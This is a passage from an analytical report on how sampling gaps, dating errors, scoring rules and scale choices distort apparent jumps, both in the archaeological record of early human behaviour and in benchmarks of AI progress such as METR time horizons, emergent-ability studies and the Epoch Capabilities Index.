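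Search effort also changes over time. *Characterizing the Late Pleistocene MSA Lithic Technology of Sibudu, KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* recounts that archaeologists neglected the Middle Stone Age until other evidence pointed to an African origin for our species. Once they turned to it, sites in southern Africa began to produce engravings, ornaments and bone tools with unexpectedly early dates. A chart of these discoveries by year of publication would rise sharply from the late 1990s, but the rise would be unrelated to what people were doing 80,000 years ago.

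### Taphonomic loss

Taphonomic loss is the destruction of evidence over time. Rivers wash sites away, sediment buries them and bone dissolves, so older periods look emptier than they were. To correct for this, archaeologists need to know what fraction of the original evidence survived, but they rarely know how much there was to begin with.

Todd Surovell and colleagues (2009), in *Correcting temporal frequency distributions for taphonomic bias*, got around this with volcanoes. As Contreras and Codding (2023), in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, explain, eruptions leave deposits on land, which erode like archaeological sites, and chemical traces in polar ice, which do not. The more the land record falls short of the ice record at a given age, the more sediment of that age has disappeared. RDocumentation's *transformSPD*, a manual page for software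 that archaeologists use, gives the resulting curve:

*n*(*t*) = 5,726,442 × (*t* + 2,176.4)^(−1.3925)

Here *t* is age in years, and *n*(*t*) is the relative amount of evidence of that age that should remain if people had produced it at a constant rate. Dividing an observed count by *n*(*t*) corrects it for loss. On this curve, a site's risk of destruction falls with age, from about 0.06 percent a year when it is new to about a tenth of that after 20,000 years.

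The table applies the correction to two invented series of site counts. The corrected figures show how many sites there would be if sites from every period had survived as well as those from the most recent one.

| Years ago | *n*(*t*) | Series A, found | Series A, corrected | Series B, found | Series B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.08 | 20 | 96 | 20 | 96 |
| 15,000 | 7.25 | 29 | 98 | 29 | 98 |
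| 10,000 | 11.71 | 47 | 98 | 94 | 196 |
| 5,000 | 24.46 | 98 | 98 | 196 | 196 |

In Series A, the number of sites rises almost fivefold, entirely because of the loss of older sites. In Series B, it rises almost tenfold, but correcting for loss leaves only a single doubling between 15,000 and 10,000 years ago. Without the correction, an archaeologist would have seen growth throughout.

The correction does not extend to the period that matters most for the human revolution. *The use of summed radiocarbon probability distributions in archaeology*, a review of methods, proposes using it only for the last 25,000 years and recommends at least 500 radiocarbon dates per analysis. If the curve did hold further back, sites from 40,000 years ago would be about two and a half times as common as sites from 80,000 years ago. That could account for a moderate rise in the number of bead sites, but not a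 fiftyfold one.

A worldwide average can also be badly wrong for a particular valley. Surovell's team offered its global formula only as a first approximation, but many researchers apply it without showing that it suits their region, according to Contreras and Codding. They compared ways of correcting for lost sites by simulating sites in the Coso Basin, in the western United States, using real data on the ages of its land surfaces. A correction based on those surfaces recovered the true pattern better than the global formula or no correction.

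The southern coast of South Africa is an example of local loss. Between about 71,000 and 59,000 years ago, the sea fell by nearly 100 meters. Wilkins and Schoville (2024), in *Did climate change make Homo sapiens innovative, and if yes, how?*, note that this left one of the Pinnacle Point sites as much as 79 kilometers from the shore. People would have had little reason to carry shellfish that far, and any camps along the old coastline are now under water. So a drop in shellfish remains at today's coastal caves would be poor evidence that people had stopped eating shellfish.

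Comparing shares instead of counts corrects for the loss of whole sites, but not for materials decaying at different speeds. Stone lasts almost indefinitely, while bone can disappear faster than the sediment around it, though bone decays more slowly in the cold. An old site may therefore lose its bone tools but keep its stone ones. So if an early African site has no bone tools, that is weaker evidence that people there didn't make them than it would be at a younger site in Ice Age Europe.

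### Late first appearances

A first appearance is the oldest known example of a behavior, and it is normally later than the behavior's origin. Archaeologists would have to be very lucky to find the first bead anyone ever made. According to Wilkins and Schoville, archaeologists also usually distinguish an invention, which is a new idea, from an innovation, which has spread widely enough to show up in the record. The oldest known bead therefore dates from some time after beads became reasonably common.

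Paleontologists met the same problem with extinctions and call it the Signor–Lipps effect. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that the last known fossil of a species is almost always older than its last living member. The gap is longer for rarer species. If an asteroid kills a hundred species in one day, their last fossils will be scattered over a long stretch of rock, and the catastrophe will look like a gradual decline.

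The same effect applies in reverse to origins. Suppose four behaviors all began 100,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found random examples of each from the 60,000 years that followed. On average, the oldest of *H* finds will date from 60,000 ÷ (*H* + 1) years after the start. A behavior with 40 finds will seem to begin about 98,500 years ago, one with ten finds 94,500 years ago, one with four 88,000 years ago, and one with a single find 70,000 years ago. Behaviors that began at the same time will therefore seem to have appeared one by one over nearly 30,000 years.

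McBrearty and Brooks inferred gradual change from scattered first dates, but sparse sampling weakens that inference because it would scatter the first dates of a sudden change too. It doesn't support a revolution 50,000 years ago, though, because it only makes first finds later than the behaviors began. If all the behaviors began together, they began at least as early as the oldest reliable find. For the set that includes the pigment and shellfish at Pinnacle Point, that means at least 164,000 years ago.

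### How much earlier the true origin could be

In 1989 David Strauss and Peter Sadler published a formula for how far a true origin could lie before the first find:

*r* = *R* × [(1 − *C*)^(−1/(*H* − 1)) − 1]

*R* is the time between the oldest and youngest finds, *H* is the number of dated finds, and *C* is the chosen confidence level. *r* is the largest gap before the oldest find that is plausible at that level.

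The calculation treats the youngest find as a fixed end point and places the true origin *r* years before the oldest find. Each of the other *H* − 1 finds could have fallen anywhere in a span of *R* + *r* years. The chance that none of them fell in the first *r* years is [*R* ÷ (*R* + *r*)] raised to the power *H* − 1. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives the 95 percent limit.

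With finds spread over 60,000 years, the formula gives these results:

| Number of dated finds | Gap at 50% confidence | Gap at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 years | 103,000 years |
| 10 | 5,000 years | 24,000 years |
| 40 | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |

Four of the sites in the earlier table of African and Israeli finds have beads or pierced shells, dating from about 100,000 years ago at Qafzeh to 40,000 at Enkapune ya Muto. With four finds over a range of 60,000 years, the first beads could be as much as 203,000 years old. In 2021 El Mehdi Sehasseh and colleagues reported shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco that are at least 142,000 years old, about 42,000 years older than the Qafzeh shells. The formula gives roughly a one in five chance of a gap at least that long, so the discovery should not have been very surprising.

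The formula assumes that the finds are independent and fall evenly at random through time. The 41 shells from Blombos violate this assumption. Their dates span only about 3,000 years, so treating every shell as a separate find gives *R* = 3,000 and *H* = 41, and the formula puts the origin of beads no more than about 230 years before the oldest shell. Older beads from Morocco and Israel show that this is wrong. The shells come from one cave, and some may come from a single string of beads, so they carry little more information about the origin of beads than one or two finds would.

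The assumption also fails when taphonomic loss has removed more of the older finds, or when a behavior starts rare and becomes common. In both cases, the true origin can be earlier than the formula allows.

Optimal linear estimation relaxes the assumption of even sampling. It uses only the oldest few finds, often about ten, and estimates the origin as a weighted sum of their dates. The weights depend on how the dates bunch toward the oldest end of the series, since the extreme values from many different distributions follow a similar pattern. In 2003, David Roberts and Andrew Solow used the method to estimate that the dodo died out in about 1690, nearly 30 years after the last confirmed sighting.

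In 2021, Alastair Key, David Roberts and Ivan Jarić introduced archaeologists to the method of estimating start dates by extrapolating from known finds. *Statistical inference of earlier origins for the first flaked stone technologies* estimated that the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple stone tools, began between 2.617 and 2.644 million years ago, 36,000 to 63,000 years before the oldest example then known. Two years later, Thomas Plummer and colleagues described Oldowan tools from Nyayanga in Kenya that are between 2.6 and 3.0 million years old. If the older part of that range is right, the estimate was too late by hundreds of thousands of years. The method can miss a long early phase in places where nobody has dug, because it relies on known finds.

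The method can also estimate when a group disappeared. In 2022, Igor Djakovic, Alastair Key and Marie Soressi applied it to the last Neanderthals and first modern humans in France and northern Spain, and estimated that the two overlapped for 1,400 to 2,900 years. Using only the dates of the last known Neanderthal sites and first known modern human sites would have given a shorter overlap, because groups tend to arrive before their first known site and survive past their last.

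### How changes in sampling create false jumps

Thin sampling can hide a real jump by spreading the earliest known examples of new behaviors over thousands of years. It can also create a false jump. If archaeologists have layers from 100,000 and 50,000 years ago but none in between, everything people invented during those 50,000 years will seem to appear at once.

The easiest way to produce a false jump, though, is to sample one part of the record more densely than another. Suppose ten behaviors are all 200,000 years old, and each is present at 5 percent of sites in every period. Archaeologists have excavated ten sites from before 50,000 years ago and a hundred from after. By the calculation at the start of this section, each behavior has a 40 percent chance of being found at the older sites and a 99 percent chance at the younger ones. On average, four of the ten will have early examples,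 and nearly all of the other six will seem to begin after 50,000 years ago.

Constantly poor sampling would delay first dates and scatter them, but it would not make them cluster at a particular time. So when several first dates do cluster, one of the first things to check is the number of excavated sites from before and after that time.

### First dates that are too early

Misdating can produce the opposite error, making a first appearance look too early. In 1996, Richard Fullagar and colleagues reported that stone tools at Jinmium, a rock shelter in northern Australia, were more than 100,000 years old, about twice the age of any other site on the continent. They dated the sediment by measuring energy that builds up in buried grains after sunlight last reaches them. Two years later, Richard Roberts and colleagues found that some grains came from rock that had crumbled in place, and that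 these grains had never received enough sunlight to reset them. The deposit was less than 10,000 years old.

The dispute over the Katanda bone points also comes from doubts about their dating. According to Discover, Brooks's methods were too experimental to convince every skeptic.

First dates are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because each is the oldest in a set of dates. If 40 beads are all exactly 50,000 years old and the dating error is typically 3,000 years in either direction, the oldest date will on average be about 56,500 years. With only four beads, it would be about 53,000. More finds bring the apparent origin closer to the truth when the dates are sound, but they also give more chances for one bad date to push it too far back. A simple check is to remove the oldest find and see how much of the argument still holds.

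The equivalent in AI benchmarks is contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions. The model's score then suggests an ability it may not have, and that ability appears in the record too early. According to Costa, a history of AI progress has to record events such as contamination findings alongside the scores.

### The public record of AI progress

Costa's audit, cited earlier, is the most direct attempt to assess how well the public record of AI can support claims about trends. It covers evidence up to August 12, 2026. Costa selected 62 AI systems and recorded 144 events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and changes of method. Twenty-seven of the systems are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model to itself and sells access. The other 35 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

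Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones by relating capability to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. This requires both figures for the same models. Very few had them:

| | Compute and METR time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Compute estimates exist for 43 of the 62 models and time horizons for 26, but few models have both. Archaeologists would face a similar problem if they had dated the layers at one group of sites and described the artifacts at another. The gaps are also systematic. Every closed model from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate, so an analyst who dropped the incomplete cases would lose the newest models. The sample can't show whether the closed models of 2026 improved because developers used more compute or because they used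 it better.

Changes to the tests themselves are the second problem. Splicing METR's old and new task sets together would create a false acceleration of about 20 percent, though this is a rough estimate from seven models, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. In raw percentages, a ten-point gain on MMLU went with a gain of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. The difference in slope almost vanished after a standard transformation for scores that cannot exceed 100 percent.

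With so few models in common, neither comparison could reliably detect a distortion much smaller than 25 percent. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent distortion would require between 23 and 31 models tested on both versions. Fewer could be enough if testers chose models that span the full range of scores. Few developers of a new benchmark will want to pay to run dozens of old models, but without those runs nobody can tell how much of a change in trend comes from the new test.

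The third problem is that the record depends on a few sources, above all METR, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the quantitative results. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa measures concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. Dividing one by that number gives 1.85, so although 16 sources contributed, the record is about as diverse as if fewer than two equal sources had produced it.

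Like the Blombos shells, METR's results are not independent of one another. They share tasks and methods, so collecting more of them would not expose a flaw in either. A second program that tested the same models on different tasks would be more useful than another 50 results from METR.

Costa says the 62 systems are a selected sample and lists four known systems it omits, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The choice of models suited the intended analysis of compute and capability, which may have increased METR's share. The lack of overlap is harder to attribute to selection, because some models were included specifically to find overlap.

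### Retired models and delayed releases

Old AI models can be lost completely, as old campsites can. Developers retire closed models when newer ones replace them, and outsiders can then no longer test the old ones. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, more than a year before METR published its first time horizons. Open-weight models last longer because anyone with a copy can run them years later.

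An ability that improved gradually can seem to appear suddenly if developers retire older models before anyone writes a test for it. Suppose four successive models would have scored 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent on a test that did not yet exist. If the developer has retired the first three by the time someone writes the test, the public record begins at 40 percent. This is a late first appearance, and as in archaeology, it often comes with a change in search effort, because researchers tend to write a test for an ability when they start to suspect that models have it. A model that could have improved the record for fast matrix multiplication would have shown no sign of this until someone gave it the problem.

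One remedy Costa lists is to rerun a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new benchmark. Because the models stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the test or how people run it. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR time horizon, so the panel would also fill the largest gap in the table. It would not directly show what the retired closed models could have done.

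Dating abilities by public release adds another delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the model had abilities that outsiders could not date. Such a lag distorts estimates of the rate of progress only if it changes over time, since a constant lag moves every point on the graph by the same amount.

If companies cut the delay before release from eight months to two over a year, the public will see 18 months of progress in 12, and progress will seem to have sped up by half. If the delay grows from two months to eight, the public will see only six months of progress in that year, and could almost miss a real doubling of the pace inside the companies. When a company withholds a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, its abilities may enter the public record only when a later model matches it.

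Outsiders could correct for these delays if developers published when each model finished training and how it scored on a fixed set of tests at that time. Costa acknowledges that companies' private records may be much denser than the public one. Company staff may therefore be able to recognize an acceleration well before anyone else can.

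## Scoring rules and scales that make smooth gains look abrupt

Even a complete record could show jumps that never happened. If archaeologists had excavated every site and outsiders had tested every AI model on the day it finished training, somebody would still have to turn their observations into scores, and the scoring rule and the units both affect the shape of the curve.

### All-or-nothing scoring

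Some tasks have many steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it finishes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Task length at which half of attempts succeed |
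|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

If the first three rows were three successive models, progress on a test of single steps would look modest and seem to be slowing, with a gain of five points and then one of four. On a test of 50-step tasks, the first model would almost always fail, the second would succeed about one time in 13, and the third three times in five. The last row adds less than a point on the single-step test but allows tasks ten times as long.

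Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that matched five-letter words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns. The models made more mistakes after the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, so errors were not independent.

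Reasoning models did not have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not carry out four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. This change in how the model worked produced a large improvement by itself, without the compounding that can make a small improvement look like a jump.

Archaeologists use an all-or-nothing score whenever they record a trait as present or absent. To make the poisoned arrows from Umhlatuzana, people had to find the right plant, extract the poison, shape a stone tip and fix it to a shaft. A group that had mastered everything except the poison would have left no poisoned arrowheads. In the record, the trait would change from absent to present when people learned the last step, even if they had taken thousands of years to learn the others. The more steps a trait requires, the more sudden its appearance is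 likely to look. Recording the steps separately, where they leave traces, would show more of the gradual build-up.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about this problem since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, described dozens of abilities as "emergent" because they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Plotted against training compute, performance stays close to random guessing up to some point and then rises well above chance.

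GPT-3 models, for example, could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² training operations. On a test of whether models understand words in context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

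If abilities really appear this way, nobody can forecast them by testing smaller models, and a dangerous ability could arrive without warning. Wei and colleagues wrote that scoring might be part of the explanation, because a rule that accepts only an exact answer could "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence." On six of the tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

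Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into predictions. Their model starts from a smooth improvement in the chance of getting each token right, a token being a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Accuracy per digit | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
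|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

As models get larger, the number of digits they get right in arithmetic problems rises steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. It kept the models' answers but scored each by how many edits would make it correct, and the sharp rise became smooth.

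"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that, with more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring rule. A small test can make a rare ability look absent, just as a few excavations can miss beads. A model with a true success rate of 0.2 percent has an 82 percent chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full credit or none. They then deliberately produced a jump in a simple network that compresses and rebuilds images. The network's average error fell smoothly as they enlarged it, but when they counted only the images whose error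 was below a chosen cutoff, it seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to rebuild images.

This is strong evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump and that some published jumps arose this way. It does not show that all of them did, and Schaeffer and colleagues said that real emergence was still possible. They could not run new tests on several of the models behind the original claims because the developers had kept them private.

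### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes the claim that the jumps "evaporate", citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet, on which results remain discontinuous under other metrics.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. For the two exam datasets, they also tracked the probability models gave the correct choice, a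 continuous measure, and still found the threshold.

This is evidence of a real threshold, but not of a jump as defined at the start of this report. Performance climbed gradually once the models' loss fell below 2.2, so only the rate of improvement changed at that point. A forecaster who saw only models with a higher loss would still have had no warning of the change.

Chance also affects whether gains look abrupt. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the models on addition problems longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer problems and one that mostly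 failed.

A simplified example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose that successful models score 90 percent and failed ones zero, and that the chance of success across four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score rises steadily, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 percent. Anyone who trains one model of each size will see only zeros and nineties, and may conclude that the ability appears only above a certain size. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of models when they used a continuous error measure, so the scoring rule had not created the split. They also found that no model succeeded below a minimum size, and that the split appeared abruptly at that size.

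Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside small language models, using copies saved during training from ten random seeds for each of five model sizes. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, the model acquired new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied those patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the missing ability.

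That experiment is the best evidence here for a real jump, because it uses a continuous measure and identifies a mechanism. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and each test was a single prompt. A benchmark averages over many skills that models learn at different times, so abrupt gains in each skill could add up to a smooth curve. Combining records from different parts of Africa can hide abrupt local changes in the same way.

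Strict scoring makes sense for some tasks. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program with one fatal bug does not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. A sharp rise in exact answers can be a real jump in usefulness, but it does not by itself show that the model's underlying skill changed just as sharply.

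Researchers have not settled how common each kind of jump is. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal changes that precede the visible jump.

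### Learning to take the test

A model may know an answer and still fail the question because it has not learned the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Models from after November 2023 scored higher than earlier models with the same training compute, by about seven points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and 19 points on GSM8K (a set of school math problems). These scores alone would suggest that developers had learned to get far more out of each unit of compute.

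The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions, and the gap between old and new models almost vanished. They concluded that the newer models' lead came mostly from more preparation for this kind of test. Such preparation differs from contamination, because a model can practice multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones on the test.

Practice also lowered the amount of training compute at which the ability seemed to emerge. The older models rose above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations without practice, and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third as many, after 64,000 practice examples. Switching to a continuous metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested, did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU.

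The practice may have taught the models new facts as well as the format, but a second experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The researchers checked which answer's full text had the highest probability under each model, instead of asking for a letter from A to D. The gap between old and new models on MMLU nearly disappeared without any extra practice. When they converted two other benchmarks to the lettered format, a large gap appeared where there had been almost none.

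Prompts can also make gains look abrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users asked them to work step by step. If testers switch to a better prompt and a new model at the same time, they may credit the model with gains that came from the prompt.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A fair and continuous score can still mislead if its units are uneven. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. 1900 to 1950 is as long as 1950 to 2000, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. A ratio scale, such as age, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. An 80,000-year-old bead is twice as old as a 40,000-year-old one.

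Any claim about speed needs at least an interval scale. The table shows four yearly models with their scores written in three ways.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Square root | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |

Progress is steady in the first row, accelerating in the second and slowing in the third, yet all three rows put the models in the same order. If a test establishes only that order, nothing in the data favors one row over the others. AI Impacts' formula for measuring a jump in years also requires more than the order, because it divides the latest gain by the typical earlier one.

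The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but it may be only an ordinal scale of ability, because the next ten questions can be much harder than the last ten.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which have equal intervals and a true zero, but equal differences in minutes need not be equal differences in capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

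On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the same update is 1.3 doublings, compared with the 8.2 needed to get from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes. The update now looks like a good but ordinary release, although neither estimate has changed.

The estimates are also uncertain. If Opus 4.5's horizon is held at 293 minutes, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 means the gain could be anywhere from 25 minutes to about 61 hours, which is more than 12 times all the progress before it. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. METR first put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for tasks it completes half the time, but at only 27 minutes for tasks it completes 80 percent of the time.

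A good argument for the logarithmic scale is that the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder for them. If each step in difficulty doubles the time a person takes, a model that improves by one step a year will double its horizon every year. The exponential curve would then come from how human completion time grows with difficulty, and the model's own progress could be steady.

Some errors also matter less on a logarithmic scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, a factor nearly as large as the ratio between the horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, and the estimated doubling time changed by less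 than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong.

Even doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. As described earlier, Fithian found little difference in difficulty for AI between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. That range covers almost four doublings, so a model improving at a constant rate would get through it quickly and then seem to slow down.

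### Floors, ceilings and saturation

Every fixed test distinguishes well between models only within a certain range of ability. Almost every model below that range scores near the floor, and almost every model above it scores near the ceiling. Suppose that ability rises by the same amount each year and that scores follow the S-shaped curve that test designers usually assume. Nine yearly scores might be 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. An observer would report that progress was accelerating if they saw only the first five scores, or stalling if they saw only the last five.

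*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the best models score above 90 percent. Krakauer also fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated ceilings of 94 percent for MMLU and 92 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These estimates are rough because they rest on seven and eight data points. The same method gave an impossible ceiling of 104 percent for a coding benchmark.

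*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, so the benchmark's ceiling may be below 100 percent. If the answer key is wrong for all of those questions, a model that always gives the right answer will score 93.5 percent. This changes the apparent size of gains near the top. A rise from 90 to 92 percent closes a fifth of the distance to 100, but more than half the distance to 93.5.

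New tests can exaggerate progress for the opposite reason. Researchers often write them to be slightly too hard for current models, so the next few models pass through the steep middle of the curve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one-year gains of 48.9 points on GPQA and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. It warns that leaked solutions and weak checks have inflated the SWE-bench results. Even without those faults, a 67-point gain would not be comparable with the few points that models were gaining on older, nearly saturated tests.

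### Scales that carry their own meaning

Some critics of AI measurement argue that a test score is an uneven measure of the skill it tests, and that the skill is an uneven measure of general capability. They conclude that there may be no correct unit of capability, in which case nobody can say how fast it is growing.

One reply is that some scales, such as the odds of winning, matter in their own right. A chess program that beats a given opponent in two games out of three has odds of 2 to 1, and one that wins four out of five has odds of 4 to 1. The second program's odds are twice as good, and someone who cares about winning doesn't need to convert them to another measure. The scale works less well outside games, because a model with twice the odds of beating a rival on a coding test may not be twice as useful to a programmer.

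Money also has a true zero and equal units. If the cost of having AI complete a certain job to a fixed standard falls from $100 to $10, the saving is real whatever one thinks about intelligence. But prices and revenue measure what AI can do only indirectly, since the price could fall because chips got cheaper, and revenue could rise because a company found more customers.

The amount of work completed is the measure closest to what most people want to know. Sinha and colleagues observe that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of a task has some economic meaning. But a model that finishes half of its 12-hour tasks does not simply replace 12 hours of labor, because someone has to find and redo the failures. The tasks also need to resemble the job. Newsroom America reports that METR's models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends on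 judgment and a computer cannot easily check. Counting only acceptable work also requires a pass mark again, and in Hong's trial, described earlier, a strict count would have put all six models at zero.

These scales meet the pessimists' objection for specific questions, such as whether a job has become cheaper or a program wins more often. They do not provide a unit for capability in general, and the pessimists seem to be right on that point.

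Some claims about speed can hold without such a unit. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on one scale, smoothly stretching that scale changes the size of every gain, but the rate just after the break is still twice the rate just before it. Smooth stretching can therefore make steady progress look like it is gradually accelerating, but it cannot create a sharp break.

New models arrive months apart, so a steep but continuous rise in scores can look like a sudden jump when there are only a few data points on either side of it. The scale itself can also create a break, most obviously where one set of tests replaces another. Some critics suspect that a break of this kind explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

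## Composite indices and the disputed speed-up of 2024

Two widely used measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, both start to rise faster in 2024. Each combines easy and hard tests into one scale, so it covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark. An error in combining the tests could also produce the faster rise, so the case for a real speed-up depends on how they were combined.

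### How benchmarks become one scale

ECI uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The score is the share of benchmark *b* that model *m* gets right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. The slope, α_b, is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its scores rise with capability.

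Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
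| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The raw scores alone make progress look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI. The formula corrects for this if the estimated slopes are right.

To see how the formula joins two benchmarks, suppose an old one and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the old benchmark and Model B scores 73 percent, which the formula converts into a ten-point lead for B. On the new benchmark, B scores 27 percent and Model C scores 50 percent, which puts C another ten points ahead. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A. A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, so the comparison depends entirely on B, which was tested on both.

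In practice, analysts have to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

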